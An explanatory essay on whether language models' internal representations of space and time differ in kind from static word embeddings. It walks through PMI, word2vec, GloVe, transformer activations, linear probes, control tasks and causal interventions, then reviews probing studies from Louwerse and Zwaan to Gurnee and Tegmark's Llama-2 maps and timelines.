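# Are the internal representations of language models a new kind of structure, or the structure of word embeddings on a larger scale?

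## Word embeddings, language model activations and linear probes

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every piece at every stage of the calculation. These lists are its internal representations. Their contents emerge in training rather than by design, so researchers often investigate them by fitting a very simple predictor that can only take a weighted sum of the numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used such predictors to recover the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They took the result as evidence that the models have basic ingredients of a model of the world.

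Word embeddings, which are older and far simpler than language models, contain much of the same information. They came into wide use in the early 2010s and give each word one fixed list of numbers, which an algorithm computes from the other words that occur near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kind of predictor to two well-known sets of embeddings and found coordinates and birth years there too. People interpret this overlap in different ways. Language models may hold a larger and better-trained version of what word embeddings already held, or they may build a different kind of structure that the same predictor also works on. Judging between these interpretations requires some knowledge of how word embeddings and language model activations are computed, and of what a weighted sum can reveal about them.

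### Static word embeddings

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps." His American contemporary Zellig Harris had a more mechanical version of the idea, in which the overlap between two words' surroundings is enough to infer how close they are in meaning. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor", for example, occur in nearly the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) points out that Firth and Harris disagreed about what counts as company. Firth included the situation in which people speak, with its objects and non-verbal actors, while Harris considered only other linguistic elements. Word embeddings follow Harris because they are learned from text alone, so any information an embedding contains about the position of Oslo came from the words around "Oslo".

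The raw material is a set of counts. A program slides a window along a large body of text, a few words to either side of each word, and records how often every pair of words falls within the same window. These are the co-occurrence statistics of the text. Raw counts mislead, because a word like "the" occurs near everything, and the usual remedy is to compare each count with what chance would produce. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, does this:

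$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of windows that contain both words, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares that contain each. Suppose a text yields 10,000 windows, of which 100 contain "Oslo", 200 contain "snow" and 20 contain both. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect 2 windows to contain both, which is 1 percent of 2 percent of 10,000. The actual number is ten times as high, so the PMI is ln 10, about 2.3. With one shared window the PMI would be ln 0.5, about −0.7, and with none it would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Practitioners often set every negative value to zero to avoid these infinite values.

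Computing the PMI for every pair of words gives an enormous table with one row per word. The rows for "Oslo" and "Reykjavik" are similar because both have high values in columns such as "snow". A static word embedding is a compressed version of one of these rows, typically a few hundred numbers long, and the main methods differ in how they compress it.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which dates from around 1990, treats whole documents as the contexts. It counts how often each word occurs in each document, then uses singular value decomposition to find the closest approximation to the resulting table that has a small, chosen number of dimensions.

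Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, never builds a table. In its "skip-gram" variant the program walks through the text and takes each word together with each of its neighbours as a real pair. For every real pair it also draws $k$ random ones. Every word has two vectors, $\vec w$ for its appearances in the centre of a window and $\vec c$ for its appearances as a neighbour, and the program estimates the probability that a pair is real as

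$$\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\vec w\cdot\vec c}}$$

It then adjusts the vectors slightly so that this number rises for real pairs and falls for random ones. After billions of these adjustments, users keep the $\vec w$ vectors and usually discard the others.

On the face of it this has little to do with tables of counts. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the procedure converges to, and the answer was the old table after all:

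$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Over a whole body of text, a given pair appears as a real one $\#(w,c)$ times and as a random one about $k\cdot\#(w)\cdot\#(c)/|D|$ times, where $\#$ stands for a count and $|D|$ for the total number of pairs. The dot product that best predicts "real" is the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers, which equals the PMI minus $\log k$. With five random pairs for each real one ($k=5$), the dot product of "Oslo" and "snow" in the example above would be 2.3 minus 1.6, or about 0.7. The large table of all dot products is the product of two thin tables, the word vectors and the neighbour vectors, so Levy and Goldberg described word2vec as implicitly factorizing a shifted PMI matrix.

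The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to be set independently. A few hundred dimensions are too few, so training produces an approximation that fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. This weighting affects performance. Vectors that Levy and Goldberg built directly from the shifted PMI table matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as word2vec did, but on grammatical analogies ("good is to best as smart is to…") word2vec found the right word in 63 percent of cases and the best table-based method in 47 percent. Their derivation also covers only the skip-gram variant of word2vec. Barenholtz notes that the widely used Google News vectors come from the other variant, which predicts the middle word from its neighbours. Both variants learn only from the same windows, so the general lesson applies to both, even if the exact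 formula may not.

GloVe, from 2014, returns to explicit counting. It fits vectors so that the dot product for a pair of words, plus an adjustable constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. *Why So Down?* (2019) cites the observation that these constants closely track each word's frequency. PMI also removes the words' frequencies from a log count, so GloVe arrives at nearly the same table by a different method. fastText, a later relative of word2vec, adds vectors for fragments of words, which helps with rare spellings.

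Two pretrained sets of word embeddings matter most here, and both represent each item with 300 numbers. The GloVe set covers 400,000 words and comes from 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire. The Google News set covers 3 million words and phrases and comes from roughly 100 billion words of news.

These vectors became famous for their arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the word nearest the result is often "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace this regularity to the co-occurrence table itself. The regularity means that changing one attribute, such as gender, shifts a vector by roughly the same amount and in the same direction whichever word one starts from. An attribute that behaves like this is easy to read off with a weighted sum of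 the vector's components.

Static embeddings assign one vector to each spelling, so "Washington" has the same vector whether it means the general, the state or the capital. The GloVe set has no entry for "Salt Lake City", so Barenholtz averages the vectors of "salt", "lake" and "city", though two of those words mostly refer to other things. Some methods avoid this problem by learning a separate vector, called an entity vector, for each identified person or place. The result of comparing static embeddings with a language model can depend on whether the static embeddings are word vectors or entity vectors.

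### Activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare place name may take four. The network first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector for each entry in its vocabulary. These vectors have 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Researchers call this input embedding layer 0. Its vectors are trained differently from GloVe's, because the network learns them along with the rest of its parameters as it learns to predict the next token. But like GloVe, the trained embedding is a fixed lookup table, so "bank" gets the same vector in every sentence.

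After that come the layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model and 80 in the largest, and each one changes the vector of every token in two steps. The first is attention, the only place where information passes from one token to another. From the vector of each token the layer computes three shorter ones: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of the tokens up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

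$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, passes through one more learned matrix, and the layer adds the outcome to the vector of token $i$. (Real models run many such comparisons side by side in each layer.) In the second step a small network transforms the vector of each token on its own and adds its result as well. When the last layer has finished, the network multiplies the vector of the final token by an output matrix, which yields a score for every token that might come next.

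A token's activation is the vector it has after a given layer in a given text, so the same token can have many activations. In "The fisherman slept on the bank" and "The cashier slept in the bank", the two vectors for "bank" are identical at layer 0. In the first layer, attention adds information from "fisherman" to one and from "cashier" to the other, so the vectors differ. Later layers can increase the difference.

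In models of this type, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a text opens with "Washington", the activation there is the same whether the sentence goes on to discuss a general or traffic jams. For the same reason, researchers who study names read the activation at the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark give the model one name at a time, either bare or after a short prompt, and save the activation of the last name token at every layer. A bare name supplies hardly any context and no sentence-specific information. Any difference between its activation and a static vector must therefore come from how the layers combine the name's tokens and from what their weights retain about the name from training.

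### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a labelled property from vectors. The technique is older than large language models. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes early studies, from 2015, that trained linear classifiers on word2vec and GloVe vectors to extract parts of speech, gender, tense and number. Researchers soon applied linear probes to the intermediate layers of deep networks as well.

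For a numerical property such as latitude the standard choice is ridge regression. Put the vectors of $n$ places in a matrix $A$, one row for each place, and their true latitudes and longitudes in a matrix $Y$. The probe is the set of weights

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

and its predictions are $A\hat W$, usually with a constant added. The first term penalizes errors, the second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without that second term the method would break down whenever a vector has more numbers than there are places in the data. A probe with 8,192 free weights can reproduce the latitudes of a few hundred cities perfectly, and in general it can do so just as well if someone has shuffled the latitudes first.

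A good fit on the training items is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode the property, so researchers test probes on held-out items. Barenholtz trains on four fifths of the items, chooses $\lambda$ using further splits of that part, and tests on the rest. A property is decodable from a set of vectors if a probe recovers it on held-out items. These items must also be new in the relevant respect. If the data are sentences and "Oslo" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can learn to recognize "Oslo" and give the right latitude even if the vectors encode no geography.

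The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the property that the predictions account for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

with $\bar y$ the mean of the true values. Take four test cities at latitudes 60, 40, 20 and 0, for which a probe predicts 50, 45, 25 and 10. The squared errors add up to 250. Guessing the mean, 30, for every city would give 2,000, so R² is 0.875. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and there is no floor: a probe that put all four cities at latitude 70 would score −3.2. R² does reward broad strokes. A probe that places every city at the centre of its country will do very well on a map of the world, even if it cannot tell the north of any country from the south.

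Many properties have no scale and are simply present or absent; a sentence describes someone in pain or it does not. Here a still simpler readout is available. Average the vectors of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$v=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. The score of a new item $x$ is the dot product $v\cdot x$, which measures how far the item lies towards the positive side. The method has no weights to optimize, so it is less prone to overfitting, but it does pick up anything else that differs on average between the two groups, including sentence length. Researchers can also add $v$ to a model's activations and observe the effect on the output.

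One can grade such scores with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item outscores a randomly chosen negative one. If three positive items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negative items score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive item scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing vectors of very different length and scale.

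A high score on unseen items can still overstate what the vectors encode. Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They used ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, and the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and keeps it wherever it occurs. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with the control task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3 percent, but reached 92.8 percent on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5. This is a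 good part of the case for linear probes, since a more powerful probe's high score can come largely from the probe itself.

Hewitt and Liang also took the static word vectors that ELMo starts from, which ignore context, and passed them through a network with random, untrained weights. A linear probe on the output labelled the part of speech of 96.3 percent of words correctly, compared with 96.6 percent on the second layer of the trained model. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one. They suggest that probes on the untrained network rely on the identity of each word, while probes on the trained one have to detect the part of speech itself.

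*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a control in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb looks nothing like natural language, and because the best solution to it is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, a measure that also counts the probe's complexity. Control tasks are still used, however. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for probe results, and recent work adapts the control to whatever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, studies models that reason step by step in writing. A probe on such a model might succeed just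 by detecting a state's position in the chain, so the control probes train on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.28 in AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

The original control is less informative for places and people, because it detects memorizing only when the same words occur in training and testing. If each city appears once and the test cities are all new, no probe can have memorized them, and the control score drops to chance for both activations and static vectors. A more informative comparison is the static baseline, which uses the same probe on the same items but replaces the model's activations with static embeddings. The amount by which the activations score above that baseline is what the language model has added to decodability. This comparison is still not quite even, because static embeddings give the probe only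 300 numbers per item, while the activations give it 8,192.

### From decoding to use

If a probe passes all these tests, the property is decodable, but the network may still not use it. Similarly, the shadows in a photograph of a street can reveal the time of day even if nobody who handles the photograph looks at them.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense therefore carried no information about the answer. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting sentence vectors with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on ordinary data with mixed tenses.

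Much of the explanation is that the networks started from ready-made GloVe vectors, which already distinguish "walked" from "walks". The networks inherited the property from these static embeddings, and it survived training without serving any purpose. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, but they still encoded some of the property. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the networks also encoded a letter that had been scattered at random. These networks were small and of an older type, which limits what one can infer about the quantities in a large transformer, but a network of any architecture can encode a property it doesn't use.

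Finding out whether a network uses a property requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear classifier for a property and deleted from every vector the directions that the classifier used. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining vectors and repeated the process until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the stripped vectors. Any deletion does some damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. BERT got 94 percent of the words right with intact vectors, and the percentages below show the effects of the deletions.

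| Property | Probe accuracy | Always naming the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
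| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily decodes phrase boundaries from BERT's representations, yet removing them does not make BERT worse at predicting words. Parts of speech are about as easy to decode, but removing them sharply reduces word-prediction accuracy, far more than the random deletions do. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe decodes a property and how much BERT depends on it, though six is a small sample.

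The row for grammatical relations shows a problem with the method. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them wrecks the network, so the comparison with random removal reveals little. The deletions also took place at the end of the network, just before it predicts a word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

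## The view that it is the same structure, learned better

Most of the evidence that language models represent the world comes from probes, and only some of it from interventions. A sceptic can accept every one of the probe results and still doubt that language models contain anything new, because similar probes worked on word vectors years earlier. Barenholtz makes this argument at length. Step by step, it goes like this:

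1. A static word vector contains only word associations.
2. Linear probes recover locations and other properties of the world from static word vectors.
3. Word associations alone are therefore enough for such a probe to succeed.
4. So a probe's success on a language model does not show that the model contains anything beyond word associations.

This conclusion concerns only the evidence, so language models may still contain something else that probes of this sort cannot reveal. The bolder claim is that a language model holds the same structure in a better-learned form. Information about which words occur together helps a language model predict the next token. Language models also learn from more text than most word embeddings did, and they can take context into account. If a crude record of word associations yields a rough map, a finer record should yield a finer map, so the sceptic expects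 language models to score higher. The bolder claim rests on a preference for the simpler explanation, and it would fail if language models did something that no improved record of associations could do.

Nobody disputes that static vectors are learned from text alone. The claim that probes succeed on them depends on experiments, many of which researchers ran before anyone probed a large language model.

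### Maps from newspapers and novels

Ordinary text seldom gives coordinates, but it contains many indirect hints about location. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but are often mentioned together because a bridge connects them. Other cities are mentioned together because they share a municipality, a development project or a natural disaster.

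Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether such hints are enough to reconstruct a map. They chose 50 of the largest cities in the United States and took samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers of the mid-1990s. For each newspaper, they ran latent semantic analysis and computed the similarity between each pair of cities' vectors. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities of their vectors as closely as possible. They supplied no coordinates. The layouts correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, where 1 would be a perfect match.

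News stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have similar vectors merely because "Tennessee" follows both names. To rule this out, Louwerse and Zwaan counted only how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a collection of a trillion words. The correlation was 0.32. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average map scored 0.56 on this measure, not much above the best newspaper. But for longitude and latitude separately, the students' estimates correlated with the true values at more than 0.8, and the newspapers' at between 0.29 and 0.61.

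These layouts also don't encode compass direction. They reflect only distances, so they would fit a map with north and south swapped just as well. Gatti et al. (2022) repeat this criticism in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, but they conclude that a geographical map can form without any spatial computation, which suits the continuity view. If they are right, finding a map inside a language model does not show that the model computes anything spatial.

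The method even works for fictional places. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, counted how often the cities of Middle-earth occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and these counts predicted where the cities lie. Readers of the books and people who had memorized a map placed the cities in similar locations, but the estimates from the counts were closer to the readers' estimates. Since Middle-earth is fictional, any geography in the counts must have come from Tolkien through the text.

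Some of the early correlations were low because of the methods. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, returned to the same 50 American cities and the same newspapers. They raised the correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers by changing settings such as the minimum document length. In a further study, they used no vectors. They computed the pointwise mutual information between each city and 1,283 other American places with known coordinates, again from the trillion-word collection. They then estimated each city's location by averaging the coordinates of the places most strongly associated with it, leaving out distant outliers. The estimates correlated with the true locations at between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many places they averaged. Association scores and averaging are therefore enough to produce a good map of the United States, given the coordinates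 of other places, which a probe also gets from its training items.

### Regression on word vectors

Mikolov and colleagues made word arithmetic famous in 2013, and capitals were among the standard examples: "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" should land near "Rome". *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2016 analysis by Linzen, which found that success on such analogies depends largely on the words already being close together. "Rome" is already near "Italy", so even an inaccurate step may land on it, which makes these analogies weaker evidence of geographical knowledge than they look.

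Regression on held-out items is a stricter test. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They took facts from Freebase, a public database, and trained a separate logistic regression for each of several hundred attributes. For numerical attributes, they measured the gap between a country's predicted and true ranks as a percentage of the number of countries ranked. The average error was 22 percent, compared with 35 percent for guessing the mean.

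| Attribute of countries | Error from word vectors | Error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Year the national anthem was adopted | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Numerical ISO code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The differences between the rows fit the idea that word vectors contain the information that people's word choices reflect. Calling codes follow geography, though they look arbitrary, and those that begin with 2 are mostly African. ISO codes follow the alphabet, which doesn't affect how people write about a country, and the vectors did worse than guessing on them.

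Gupta and colleagues also computed the distances between test cities from the predicted coordinates. These distances had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for the raw similarities between the word vectors. For countries, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.36. The regression wrongly moved Nauru and French Polynesia from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius lie, and it shifted Panama and Nicaragua towards South America. Both errors make sense if the predicted coordinates reflect which places people describe in similar terms.

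Konkol and colleagues fitted a linear map from word vectors to points on a globe using 124 well-known cities, then measured its error in kilometres on 316 others. Placing cities at random would give an average error of about 10,000 km. The average error was 2,604 km with GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words and 1,985 km with a word2vec model. The best result, 1,437 km, came from latent semantic analysis, the oldest method in the comparison. Many of the worst errors involved cities that share a name with someone more famous, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the chancellor).

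GloVe became more accurate with scale. Its average error fell from 3,776 to 2,604 km when the vectors grew from 50 numbers to 300, and to 2,044 km when the training text grew from 6 billion words to 840 billion. This fits the view that longer vectors and more text capture the same structure more accurately. But latent semantic analysis, trained only on Wikipedia, did better than the largest GloVe model, so the method and the type of text also matter.

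### Size, danger and temperature

Place names might be a special case, because neighbouring places obviously share vocabulary. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) examines properties such as size, danger and temperature, in categories ranging from animals and clothing to sports and first names. To rank animals by size, the researchers subtracted each of the GloVe vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences. The dot product of this average with an animal's vector is the animal's predicted size. The method needs no training, so its success cannot come from memorized answers.

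They ran 52 such experiments, most with about 50 items, and compared the predictions with ratings from 25 people in each. The median correlation was 0.47, and the agreement was statistically significant in 32 of the 52 experiments. The method recovered danger in every category where they tested it, but size only in some, including animals and mythological creatures. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for how expensive cities are. Using only one end of a scale, such as "large" without "small", reduced the median to 0.06, so the information lies in the contrast between the opposites. The ratings reflect what people believe about the items, and comparing the predictions for animals with a zoologist's measurements might have given different results.

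### Early transformers against word2vec

None of these experiments shows whether a language model does better. Liétard and colleagues tested this by comparing word2vec with five transformers (GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT) on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They placed each name in short sentences such as "She moved to…" and averaged the activations of the last four layers. They then used probes to predict coordinates and populations. In a separate test, the task was to predict whether two countries share a border. The coordinate and population scores below are the fraction by which the error falls relative to a probe trained on shuffled answers, so 0 means no better than this control and 1 means perfect.

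| Model | Coordinates, linear probe | Coordinates, small network as probe | Population, linear probe | Population, small network as probe | Borders, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| BERT, base | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| BERT, large | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
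| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

With a linear probe, only the large BERT model predicted coordinates better than word2vec, and no language model did when the probe was a small neural network. Both larger models did better than their smaller versions, so Liétard and colleagues concluded that geographic knowledge is available from co-occurrence statistics and that bigger models extract more of it. Every model's predictions were imprecise, with average errors of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km.

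Several features of the design favoured word2vec. It was trained on about thirty times as much text as BERT. Liétard and colleagues did not tune the linear probes' penalty on large weights for each model, although a fixed penalty affects vectors of different scales unequally. They also averaged the vectors for all the tokens of a name, which in GPT-2 mixes vectors that represent the whole name with vectors that represent only part of it. GPT-2 is the only one of the five models that reads strictly left to right, as Llama-2 does, and it came last in nearly every test. The experiment shows that a transformer does not automatically improve on word vectors, but it is weak evidence about what a much larger one can do.

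### How critics used this history in 2023

When Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2's activations contain linear representations of space and time, several readers found the result familiar. Sebastian Ruder (2023), in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a post in his language technology newsletter, called it "pretty cool" but not very surprising. He pointed to the capital-city analogies and to later work that had extracted map-like representations from much smaller models, and argued that a model therefore doesn't have to be large to encode spatial information. Researchers would have to compare recent models with older ones directly to learn whether the recent ones represent space better. Some of the work he listed had trained models on texts labelled with locations, so it is weaker evidence of what models can learn from text alone. Ruder mainly criticized the finding's lack of novelty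 and the missing baselines, and someone could accept both criticisms and still think that Llama-2 represents space in a new way.

The defence is that the earlier studies were too small, and their results too weak, for a fair comparison. Barenholtz reports that Gurnee and Tegmark discounted the study by Liétard and colleagues because it covered only a few hundred cities and used small models. The objection about model size is fair, because the largest of those transformers had 24 layers, while the largest Llama-2 has 80. But the study covered 3,527 cities, not a few hundred.

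The defence is partly right about the older literature in general. Louwerse and Zwaan used 50 large cities and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and Konkol and colleagues used 440 cities with one-word, unambiguous names. Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide set has nearly 40,000 places, most of them far more obscure. But Gupta and colleagues used a larger sample than the other older studies and got a strong result, with 1,645 cities and a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and true distances. Low scores on small samples also cannot show that word vectors lack the information, because nobody had tested them on Gurnee and Tegmark's larger set.

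The older studies provide much less evidence about time. The only dates they tested were attributes of countries, such as when they were founded, and word vectors did worse than guessing on one attribute and better than guessing on another. The studies did not test whether word vectors reveal when a person lived. Before 2023, the continuity argument had strong support for places, moderate support for properties like danger and size, and very little for historical time.

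### The opposite lesson

Some people accept all of these results and conclude that word2vec is more impressive than its critics think. Probes succeed on new items when applied to word2vec, so either such success does not show that vectors contain knowledge about the world, or word2vec has learned something about the world. Defenders of continuity choose the first option, but one can just as well choose the second.

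Konkol and colleagues took this second course years before the dispute over Llama-2. They wrote that their results prove embeddings capture "nontrivial knowledge about the world" as well as similarity between words. Grand and colleagues likewise say that the geometry of word embeddings explicitly represents world knowledge. In the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022), Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on the Grand study, extended the point to people, calling co-occurrence "one very powerful source of learning" about things we may never have perceived ourselves.

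On this view, static vectors contain information about the world even though an algorithm computes them only from word associations. The width of a tree ring is a fact about wood, but it also indicates how much rain fell that year. Similarly, if the names of two cities appear with similar words because the cities are near each other, then a record of those associations also contains information about the cities' nearness.

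A defender of continuity can answer that the tree has no model of the weather, and that knowledge ought to require more than carrying information. The misplaced islands seem to support this answer, since a system that knew where Nauru is would not put it near the Seychelles merely because people describe both as beautiful islands. But errors that follow associations cannot by themselves rule out knowledge, because people make them too. In a classic experiment that Louwerse and Zwaan mention, participants misjudged whether Reno, in Nevada, lies west of San Diego, in California. It does, but people apparently reason from the positions of the states, and we don't conclude from this that they know no geography.

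Whoever is right about word2vec, the reversal does not make language models different in kind. If a table of word vectors encodes a little geography and Llama-2 encodes a lot, they differ only in degree. Showing that language models build something further would require a result that a static table could not match, even with better training.

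## The view that language models build something further

People who think that language models build something further usually start from the training task. Text describes a world, so a network that predicts text well must capture a great deal about that world, and the most compact way to capture it may be to model the world itself. For example, a thousand cities make 499,500 pairs, and a system could store a separate distance for each pair. If it instead stored two coordinates for each city, it would need only 2,000 numbers and could calculate any distance from them, even between cities that no text has ever mentioned together.

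Gurnee and Tegmark contrast two hypotheses. One is that language models learn "a massive collection of correlations" and have no coherent model of whatever produced the text. The other is that they learn compact, coherent models of whatever produced the text while compressing their training data. A reader called whestler, commenting on jacob_drori's LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), argued informally for the second hypothesis, saying that if a large set of data is "entangled with reality", the simplest model that predicts the data will look like reality.

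This argument shows what would help a predictor, but training may not find it. The argument also applies to word embeddings up to a point, because they too compress a table of co-occurrences. Researchers have to examine the activations of large language models to find out whether they contain compact models of the world.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Most of the dispute is about a study that Gurnee and Tegmark released in 2023 and published in 2024. They took the question "as literally as possible" and tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. To do this, they compiled six datasets that paired each name with coordinates or a date.

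The worldwide places come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and include cities, lakes and buildings whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years. The American set adds counties, colleges and zip codes. The New York set lists schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with up to 350 of the most famous from each decade. Of the other two sets, one contains songs, films and books from 1950 onwards, and the other contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark put all works by the same creator on the same side of the split between training and test items, so that a probe could not date a song based on other songs by the same singer in its training data.

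They trained a linear probe on the last-token activations of every layer. The table gives R² on held-out items for the layer 60 percent of the way through each model. The last column gives the result for the largest model with a small neural network as the probe.

| Dataset | Items | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, small network as probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
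| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Scores rise with model size on all six datasets. Within a model, they rise steadily through the first half of the layers and then level off. Pythia, a family of smaller open models, scores much lower, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to its smaller training set (300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2). The small neural network never improves on the linear probe by more than about 0.02, and on some datasets it does worse. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models encode space and time linearly, or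 at least in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum. Earlier evidence for linear encoding mostly concerned binary or categorical properties.

Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference to the probe's scores. Gurnee and Tegmark had reason to expect this, because a model processes text from left to right, without access to what follows the name, so training should reward it for making facts about the place available in advance. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. With headlines, the probe did better on the activation at a full stop after the headline than on the activation at its last word, perhaps because the model collects a summary of the headline at the full stop.

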